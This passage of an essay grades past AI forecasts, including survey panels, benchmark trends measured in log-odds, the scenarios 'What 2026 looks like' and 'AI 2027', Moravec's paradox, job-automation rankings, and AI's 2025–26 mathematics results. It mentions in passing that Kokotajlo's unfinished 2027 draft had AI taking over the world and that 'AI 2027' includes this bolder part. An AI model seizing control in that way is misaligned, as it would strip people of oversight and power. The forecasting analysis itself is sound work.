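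Here too, some of the error came from poor information about the present. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But the panelists had seen a starting figure of 2% from an early version of a paper. Murphy and colleagues explain that a later version gave a range for November 2024 with a midpoint of 4.1%. AI may therefore have reached the 4% level before the panelists made their forecast.

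### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd gives two reasons for forecasting slower progress than occurred. The first is that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would continue. So Todd often chose a forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

A compromise between the old trend and the new one is wrong whichever continues. If a quantity that used to double every year starts to quadruple every year, the old trend would multiply it by 4 over two years and the new one by 16. The midpoint, counted in doublings, is 8, which is double the actual value if the old trend returns and half of it if the new one lasts. A range from 4 to 16 would describe the forecaster's uncertainty better than any single number.

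Many panelists seem to have expected a slowdown. One LEAP question was about the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Task length is the time a human expert would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of that year and 8 hours by 2030. Each increase is about 1.2 doublings, so the experts were predicting as much progress in the next eight months as in the three or four years after that. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

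Forecasters had some reason to expect revenue growth to slow. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) notes that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely more than double it in a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye suggest that the latest surge may have come from coding agents (AI systems that write software over many steps), which became good enough to be widely useful in late 2025. If so, growth may come in spurts, and anyone who extends the trend is assuming that another spurt will follow.

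When growth is exponential, even a small doubt about its pace can change a forecast greatly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a panelist predicts that driverless cars will provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, with the share roughly doubling each year to 17.3% in 2030. A single year without growth, perhaps after an accident and new regulation, would halve the 2030 figure.

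Trusting the faster trend would not have improved every forecast either. People who answered the AI Digest survey after o3 overestimated FrontierMath scores, and the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected FrontierMath to pass 50% in 2025 and considered 75% a reasonable forecast.

Todd's second reason was misreading how benchmark scores rise. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near zero, quickly through the middle and slowly again near 100%, so early progress looks smaller than it is. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, even though it adds only two percentage points.

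The odds of solving a problem make this clearer. A model that scores 2% solves 2 problems for every 98 it fails, so its odds are 1 to 49. At 4% they are 1 to 24, about twice as high. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, the log-odds are log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and a rise of 1 means the odds have doubled.

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Odds multiplied by | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
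| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.04 | 1.03 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 1.23 | 0.30 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 2.25 | 1.17 |

If a model starts at 2% and its odds double at regular intervals, its score goes 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%, 91%. The first three steps add 12 points and the next three add 43, although the underlying progress is the same. Someone who extends a straight line through the first few scores will forecast later scores that are far too low.

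A forecaster who measures progress in odds still has to choose which trend to continue. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% before o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Another year at that rate would give 96% at the end of 2026, in line with the 94% that AI reached by September. If the trend starts instead from the 24% that OpenAI reported for o3 in December 2024, the odds slightly more than doubled in 2025, and another year at that rate would give 60%. Both calculations use the right scale, but their results differ by 36 points because they use starting points a few weeks apart.

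The Hypermind forecasters had already avoided this mistake in 2021. From 6.9% on MATH, they predicted scores of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% in successive years. Each step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by between 1.7 and 2.4, so they expected fairly steady progress along an S-shaped curve. They were roughly right about the shape but underestimated the rate, as the odds rose almost fourteenfold in the first year.

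Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since. In the 2022 tournament, LEAP's superforecasters expected less from AI than the experts did, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median forecast.

### Errors that earlier dates would not fix

Most of these misses are errors of speed that earlier dates would reduce, but earlier dates would make others worse. The AI Digest forecasters underestimated revenue but predicted that about three times as many Americans would name technology the country's top problem as actually did. Assuming faster change in both would have improved the revenue forecast and made the forecast of public concern worse.

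A larger set of questions shows the same pattern. In 2019 the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from its users. An analysis it published in 2023 covers the 69 questions that had clear answers by then. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the questions they showed no overall bias, as in the second history of the toy example. The split may have little to do with AI itself, because some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a given half-year may depend on conference deadlines.

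The AI Digest forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and it did. A model could qualify for the high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Many forecasters argued that new kinds of threat would be too difficult. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but GPT-5.2 seems to have qualified by helping people with basic training. These forecasters misjudged how a model would reach the high rating because they had considered only the first route.

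OpenAI also rated how well its models could persuade people, and the median forecaster gave a 40% chance that this rating would rise from medium to high. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, so the organizers had to cancel the question and no forecaster was scored on it. The question allowed only yes or no, so OpenAI dropping the rating was an unlisted outcome, and no change of date would have made either answer right. Nobody could learn from the question whether AI models had become more persuasive, which was presumably its purpose.

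### Only measurable things become questions

Organizers can score a forecast only if someone can check the result on a known date. Benchmarks are well suited to this. FrontierMath problems, for example, have answers such as numbers or matrices that a computer can check. But a task that is easy to grade automatically can be unlike the work it is meant to represent. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code, so a high score doesn't show that AI can do the research by itself.

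A benchmark also has to exist before anyone can forecast scores on it. The 2021 contest covered two language benchmarks, two vision benchmarks and two questions about computing power. A forecaster who already suspected that coding agents would become a huge business could not register that prediction in the contest. Revenue questions don't capture such predictions either, because a forecaster can predict the right total without knowing which product will earn the money.

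Short-term questions also resolve first. Only 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had come due, and the next group comes due in 2030. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment similarly complains that the questions settled so far on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasters, favour short-term topics with plenty of data. Less data exists on real-world effects, which Epoch AI suggests is partly why the AI Digest forecasters predicted them less accurately than benchmark scores.

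Organizers sometimes resolve a broad question by asking people to judge the outcome. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. LEAP's organizers instead ask when more than half of their own panelists will agree that it exists.

LEAP also describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues report this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the answer is not a probability that rapid progress will happen, because someone who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose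 "rapid" is also certain that most will not.

With a clearer question, panelists in 2030 would still have to rate AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, even if AI had advanced quickly in mathematics and barely improved at folding laundry.

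## Written scenarios of the coming years, graded claim by claim

A LEAP panelist answers the questions the organizers thought to ask, but someone writing a scenario (a dated story about how the future might go) chooses what to cover. To describe 2024, the writer has to decide what people use AI for, how the systems work, who sells them and perhaps even who is president. A grader can then look for things that happened in the story but not in reality, or the other way round. The writer also gives causes for events, so the grader can check whether a predicted event happened for the predicted reason.

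### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 that he could, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He expected reality to depart from the story quickly. When a passage seemed implausible but he couldn't think of anything better, he left it in.

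He reviewed the story year by year in Collier's 2026 interview for Asterisk magazine, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table sorts the story's main claims.

| Verdict | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Companies train text predictors to be chatbots (2022) | ChatGPT came out in late 2022 |
| Right | Revenue can repay training costs within about a year (2023) | OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $2 billion in 2023 |
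| Right | Developers make models run longer before answering (2025) | Models write out long chains of reasoning |
| Right | AI assistants become useful for serious work (2026) | They did |
| Mistimed | The US and China fight over chips with export controls (2024) | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
| Mistimed | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts (2025) | Late 2022, with some caveats |
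| Wrong | New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | The shortage got worse |
| Wrong | Hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly (2024) | Growth continued |
| Wrong | AI propaganda surges and the internet splits into rival territories (2024–26) | Apparently much less than he feared |
| Wrong | Agents come from training language models on games (2025–26) | They came from training on coding, mathematics and web research |
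| Missing | | AI solves open problems in mathematics |
| Missing | | Coding agents become a huge business |

Kokotajlo's most accurate predictions were about the form AI systems would take, which the milestone surveys mostly could not record. He told Collier he had kept asking what the obvious next step was. Developers with a text-predicting program could train it to hold a conversation, then to write notes to itself while working on a problem, then to work alongside other models that check its output. He called these groups of models "bureaucracies", and developers now call them agent frameworks. He thinks he was lucky to get the years so close to right.

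But he was wrong about how agents would be developed. In the story, AI masters Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate and betray one another, and companies then turn the same technology into assistants. He correctly predicted that companies would combine language models with reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding good results, but games had little to do with how agents came about. A program called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, years before useful agents existed.

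This mistake was in how the story linked two events, so separate forecast questions about each event would have missed it. A question about Diplomacy would have shown that AI progressed faster than predicted, needing little more than a year instead of about four, and a question about assistants in 2026 would have shown no error.

The last two rows of the table are outcomes that the story doesn't list. The story never mentions mathematics, and its only example of AI writing software is an assistant that builds a professor's website. In its version of 2025, AI systems still can't produce useful new ideas except by luck.

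Writing the story led Kokotajlo to ask what chatbots would learn to tell people about their own feelings, a question he says nobody was asking in 2021. He guessed that companies would try to train chatbots to deny having any, that users would find this boring, and that chatbots would end up describing their pains, pleasures and hopes for world peace. He now considers this partly right. Chatbots did flatly deny having feelings at first, and some companies have since moved away from that, but he thinks he overestimated the pressure from the market. He also didn't foresee that people would post chatbots' remarks online, where developers would collect them as training data for later models. One good question is weak evidence that writing scenarios reliably uncovers such things, and experiments would be needed to test whether it does.

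### An outside grader

Kokotajlo was reviewing his own work in that interview. A year earlier, *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (Spicer, 2025) had selected and graded 35 predictions from the first three years of the story.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(Spicer's own totals of 8 and 6 for the last two columns are addition errors.) Just over half the predictions were fully right. The share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, which isn't surprising because each year's predictions build on an imagined previous year.

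Some of these predictions, such as "The hype is building," were easy to get right, so Spicer also rated each one's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Kokotajlo's wrong predictions all scored at least 3, but he also got some difficult ones right. For example, he predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic), which Spicer considered one of the most impressive predictions in the story.

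The checking was fairly loose, however. Spicer spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. The evidence first offered for the training-run prediction was a model that had used 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fourteenth of the predicted figure, though a reader later suggested a better example, at 3 × 10²⁵. Spicer also praised the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but Collier counts it as a miss. The grading was not entirely independent either, because Spicer changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who published a new scenario with Kokotajlo less than two months later.

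### Technical and political claims

Spicer had the impression that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that the technical claims held up and the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo argues that forecasters could predict what AI would be able to do by extending measured curves, but no curve shows how voters will respond to job losses or whether the US and China will negotiate.

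Kokotajlo extended a political trend that later reversed. He told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be on the left and moderated content accordingly. He expected them to use AI to do this more effectively, and their opponents to build their own internet. In the story, a "Christian Coalition" has its own email program, social network and payment system. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some of the companies switched to supporting Donald Trump. The story also mentions in passing that Harris won the 2024 election, when in fact Trump did.

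The contrast is real, I think, but a count of hits and misses exaggerates it.

The four misses Nardo lists (propaganda, a divided internet, censorship and political persuasion) all belong to one storyline, so they are closer to one large error than to four. Kokotajlo also anticipated a geopolitical development, the chip controls, and made technical errors about chip factories and the route to agents.

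Political claims are also harder to grade. Kokotajlo concedes he was probably wrong about propaganda, but he told Collier that the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* shows a similar split. Readers of *How did Leo do* (2026), a review of the essay, thought the essay's forecasts had done well except on the race between the US and China, which was central to its argument. The language model Claude did most of the grading, which is a reason for caution. When Spicer had an older model without web access grade some of Kokotajlo's predictions, its scores differed from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2.

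### "AI 2027"

The new scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its research until its systems surpass humans at every task during 2027. The five authors wrote it period by period, threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

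In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario they had co-written. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they revised this to about 75%.

OpenAI's valuation illustrates what "pace" means here. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months later, but OpenAI took six months, until October. Dividing the scenario's time by the actual time gives a pace of between a third and a half.

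Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace for each of 15 predictions, grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Without the grouping, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. Those figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, considers those seven less informative about what AI can do. That is a judgment call, but it made their own scenario look worse.

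They then adjusted the scenario's dates to match that pace. Coding becomes fully automated about 21 months into the story, and superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work) arrives after about 33 months.

- At 65%: 21 / 0.65 = 32 months, or late 2027, and 33 / 0.65 = 51 months, or mid-2029
- At 75%: 21 / 0.75 = 28 months, or August 2027, and 33 / 0.75 = 44 months, or the end of 2028

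This calculation treats every miss as an error of speed, as Levermore did when multiplying all the survey dates by one number. But not every measure fell behind the scenario. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. In the scenario, the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%.

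One result depends on which forecast the grader uses. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published, which contained an error. Readers who had only the graph could fairly hold them to the lower figure.

### Claims without numbers

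Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's other claims for 2025 to be on track. Companies did advertise agents as personal assistants that could make purchases, few people used them, and more specialised coding agents began to change how programmers work. Some of the claims were easy to get right, though. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge, for example, that the scenario's description of how companies train models was already true when it was published.

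Other claims were too vague to grade. The scenario has developers updating their models "frequently", and a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that the authors never defined the word. The same reader noticed a miss that the grading left out. In the scenario, OpenBrain seems to keep its best systems to itself for months, whereas companies in 2025 appeared to release theirs soon after building them. One author agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it. A commenter on another copy of the post said that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned", meaning it has the goals its developers intended, until something goes badly wrong.

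Self-grading therefore let at least one error through, but the authors also published their figures and marked themselves down on points that a reader might have missed. For example, they had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and they now estimate that the leading American company is at most two months ahead.

Parts of the *AI 2027* scenario for 2026 are specific enough for anyone to check. In the scenario, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research in the middle of the year and directs computing power to one leading company. Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. The scenario also has the stock market rising 30% and 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington by the end of the year.

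### The November 2026 update

The scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up AI research. In the February grading, this speedup was one of the measures furthest behind, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. They estimated that the speedup at the end of that year was about the same as the scenario's starting value.

METR estimated that by November Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 = 1.74). That was ahead of the scenario, which doesn't reach that level until about five months later.

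The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation would put AI's part between 1.2 and 2.4. Some of the apparent jump since February may come from better information about what happens inside Anthropic. But if the estimate is roughly right, the single pace of 65% or 75% was a poor guide to the measure that matters most for the rest of the story.

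The AI Futures Project had been moving away from its own scenario. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November. On this point, the scenario has so far been more accurate than the more careful model that followed it.

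After METR's report, everyone who wrote the November update predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

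### Which scenarios people remember

People are more likely to grade a scenario if it already seems to have come true. If 20 people each write one, and each scenario has an independent 5% chance of looking impressive five years later by luck alone, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Any that do will probably get most of the attention.

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo challenged future critics to produce a scenario they had written in 2021 that was as detailed as his and more accurate. He knew of few comparable attempts, and the best he could cite, by the researcher Paul Christiano, gave no dates. If few people were writing such scenarios, luck is a less likely explanation for his success. But he wrote his for a workshop, and any other scenarios written there should be included in the comparison.

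"AI 2027" is a better test because it became famous before anyone could know whether it was accurate, so people can't have picked it out for being right. They may have noticed it because it was vivid. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Marcus compared its style to a thriller and noted that Vice President Vance claimed to have read it.

The 2021 story also benefits from where it stops. Kokotajlo had an unfinished draft for 2027 in which AI takes over the world, but he later wrote that he "chickened out" of continuing, so the graders have marked only the milder part of what he expected. "AI 2027" includes the bolder part. At least one sceptic has published rival predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI won't outperform most programmers or AI researchers by the end of that year.

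### The most likely story is not the middle forecast

A writer who chooses the most likely next event at each step will tend to produce a story that moves too fast. Suppose a project has three stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. One year is the most likely length for every stage, so in the story the project finishes in three years. But the chance that all three stages take one year is 0.6³, or 22%. There is a 65% chance that at most one stage takes three years and the project finishes within five. The median is therefore five years, two years longer than in the story.

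Kokotajlo and colleagues have made a similar distinction about the dates in "AI 2027". In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. One co-author, commenting on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, put the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. That co-author thought there was about a four in five chance that reality would be slower, so a pace of 75% doesn't show that the co-author's forecast was too fast.

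## Which abilities came first, against older theories of what is hard

Kokotajlo worked out his scenarios one year at a time. Many older predictions were based instead on a theory about which tasks are hard for machines and why. Such a theory can be wrong even if it includes no dates.

### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made four predictions about what computers would do within ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes the first two, that a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The other two were that a computer would compose music that critics admired and that theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Simon (1998), replying to a professor who wanted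 a citation, confirmed that the predictions dated from a 1957 conference.

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. That took 39.5 years instead of the predicted ten, an error of +2 on the doubling scale. The theorem is harder to date because the date depends on which proof counts as important. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. If that was important enough, both achievements took about four times as long as predicted, and the same correction would fix both predictions. If only a famous problem counts, the theorem came in 2026 and its error is about +2.8.

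In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but "they will not be exclusively chess programs" (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). They would have general intelligence, and one of them might be bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry.

Deep Blue could only play chess. For each legal move, it searched through the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps. It then scored each resulting position and played the move that led to the best one. According to The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), the machine scored up to 330 million positions a second, while Kasparov weighed perhaps a few dozen before choosing a move.

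Hofstadter gave no date, so his prediction can't have been wrong about speed. It was wrong about the form progress would take, and also about the order, because he expected general intelligence to come first. He had assumed that a machine would need whatever a human needs to play well. He later changed his mind about how far machines could go. Davis remembers finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979, but admits this could be hindsight.

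### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was "difficult or impossible". This became known as Moravec's paradox, because people find checkers and intelligence tests harder than perceiving and moving.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because humans are not very good at it, so a machine has less to match.

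This has held up well for movement. Robots still can't fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant, and as of 2023 neither grader of the 2016 survey had counted any of its three robotics tasks as achieved.

For at least six years, AI was more reliable at naming what is in a photograph than at solving simple word problems in mathematics. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported that their neural network misclassified 4.94% of the photographs in a standard test, against an estimated 5.1% for a person. Naming what is in a photograph is only a small part of what a child's eyes and brain do. Programs had been solving some school word problems since the 1960s, but none could do so reliably in 2015. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, recall that AI systems still struggled with simple word problems in 2021.

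Which abilities are hard for a computer depends on the method used to build them. Arithmetic is easy and vision is hard for a programmer writing out rules by hand, and ordinary programs have done arithmetic perfectly since the 1940s, which fits Moravec's ranking. Networks that learn from examples managed vision first. Moravec was describing the programs of 1988, so his paradox is little help in predicting what would happen once developers built something else.

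### Which jobs looked safe

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne applied a theory of difficulty to the whole labour market in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They named three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. With other researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on nine measures of what each job requires, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, and used it to rate 702 occupations. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two, and that well-paid, highly educated workers were generally the safest.

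Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, started from language models instead. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for it, without loss of quality. On that measure, well-paid jobs tended to be more exposed. The table compares the two for a few occupations. The figures from *GPTs are GPTs* are based on human ratings and include software that developers could build on top of a language model.

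| Occupation | Chance of automation (2013) | Tasks exposed (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 5% | 100% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | 100% |
| Tax preparers | 99% | 100% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 0% |

The columns measure different things. A mathematician who can do every task in half the time may keep the job or take on more work, while a dishwasher whose job is automated loses it. Only the rankings are comparable, and they are close to opposite except for tax preparers.

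Records of AI use look more like the 2023 column. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched conversations with the language model Claude to occupations. Computer and mathematical work accounted for 37% of the conversations, and farming, fishing and forestry for 0.1%. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) found that programmers' tasks were among the most heavily covered, and found no measurable use for the tasks of cooks or dishwashers. Both analyses come from Anthropic, which makes Claude and has many programmers among its customers, so the exact shares would probably differ elsewhere.

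Frey and Osborne were right that manipulation would be a bottleneck, though their model gave it too little weight when it rated dishwashers. Their bigger mistake was about creative intelligence. They expected originality to make mathematicians and writers among the last workers to face automation, but language models reached those workers' tasks first. Dishwashers could still lose their jobs by 2033, within the decade or two of the forecast, but the predicted order would still be wrong, because machines had already learned to write novel-length text and prove theorems.

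### What forecasters expected of mathematics

Many computer scientists used to expect that AI would prove famous theorems only late in its development. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, colleagues who doubted that AI could take over the world said there would be plenty of warning before it was time to panic. They expected that warning to include AI solutions to the Clay Millennium Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

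That is one person's memory, but forecasts recorded at the time agree with it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

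The median LEAP expert in Murphy and colleagues' report sounds more optimistic, with a 60% chance that AI would at least help substantially to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. But this figure requires hardly any acceleration. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention them. Between 1975 and 2025, mathematicians solved about 1% of the leading problems each year. Six Millennium problems were still open in 2025. At the usual rate, the chance of at least one solution in the next 15 years was:

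1 − 0.99^(6 × 15) = 1 − 0.99^90 = 60%

So a panelist could have reached 60% by assuming that mathematics would progress at its normal pace and that AI would contribute to the results. But the Millennium problems may be harder than the average famous problem, and if so, the panel expected AI to speed up progress somewhat.

Forecasts stayed cautious until very late. isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, put that question to Metaculus users, who in November 2025 gave a 38% chance of yes. In June 2026, three months before an AI solved one, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, though, and the question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, which takes time. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive,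 as one of the few who saw the advance coming. Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Mathematicians had direct evidence for their caution. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, regularly asked models for ideas about open problems. He called the answers "almost always sort of nonsense" in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an early 2026 interview on Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*.

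### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) puts the tipping point at the July 2025 math olympiad, where several models solved five of the six problems. Few mathematicians had expected that so soon. But olympiad problems have known answers, and solving them did not guarantee success in research. The Putnam competition followed in December.

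The research results began in earnest in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In June the best model still got only six or seven out of ten on First Proof, a set of research-level problems (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to settle the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, according to Fortune (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* lists the next batch, which included the first improvement since 1978 to a bound on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions.

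On 8 September OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, about the equations of fluid flow. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* calls it the culmination of the summer. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected strongly to how AI companies were treating their field, so they had no reason to exaggerate the models' abilities, but they still wrote that the models can "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

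OpenAI released results on another 372 open problems on 6 October. According to Leech and colleagues, it presents 63% of these as full solutions. The company had tried about 4,000 problems, so even a model this strong made headway on fewer than one in ten. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. On 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

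Binder counts 32 of the 100 most-studied problems as resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. AI resolved five of the top ten, so it didn't start with the obscure ones.

The 2024 survey's forecast now looks like the worst in the record. Researchers expected a famous problem to be solved in about 29 years, but it took 1.7. That is an error of −4.1, compared with −1.8 for the 2016 Putnam forecast.

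Within mathematics, forecasters mostly misjudged the speed of progress. AI won olympiad gold, then matched the best Putnam entrants, then solved research problems, then a Millennium problem, which is roughly the order most people would have guessed. The 2024 survey's forecasts for mathematics would have been about right if every wait had been 17 times shorter. But applying the same correction to all of AI would turn a ten-year forecast for a household robot into a seven-month one. Forecasters got the order wrong when they judged how soon mathematics would arrive relative to everything else.

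Todd's explanation of the 7% shows how someone could follow the field closely and still miss this. Todd expected slower progress on FrontierMath and a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Epoch AI had found that forecasts of the 2025 FrontierMath score were almost exactly right, but the score alone could not measure how wide that gap was.

### The route to the proofs

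For years, one prominent plan for machine mathematics relied on formal proof. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one, usually in a programming language called Lean. In 2019 Daniel Selsam, Leonardo de Moura and others set up the IMO Grand Challenge, which called for a program that would receive olympiad problems in Lean and answer in Lean. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped the company reach a silver-medal score in 2024, and Axiom's Putnam system both worked this way.

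In 2025 the start-up Harmonic reached gold level on the olympiad problems with its system Aristotle, which also wrote its proofs in Lean. The gold-medal systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were language models that read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in prose instead of Lean, so they would not have counted under the 2019 wording.

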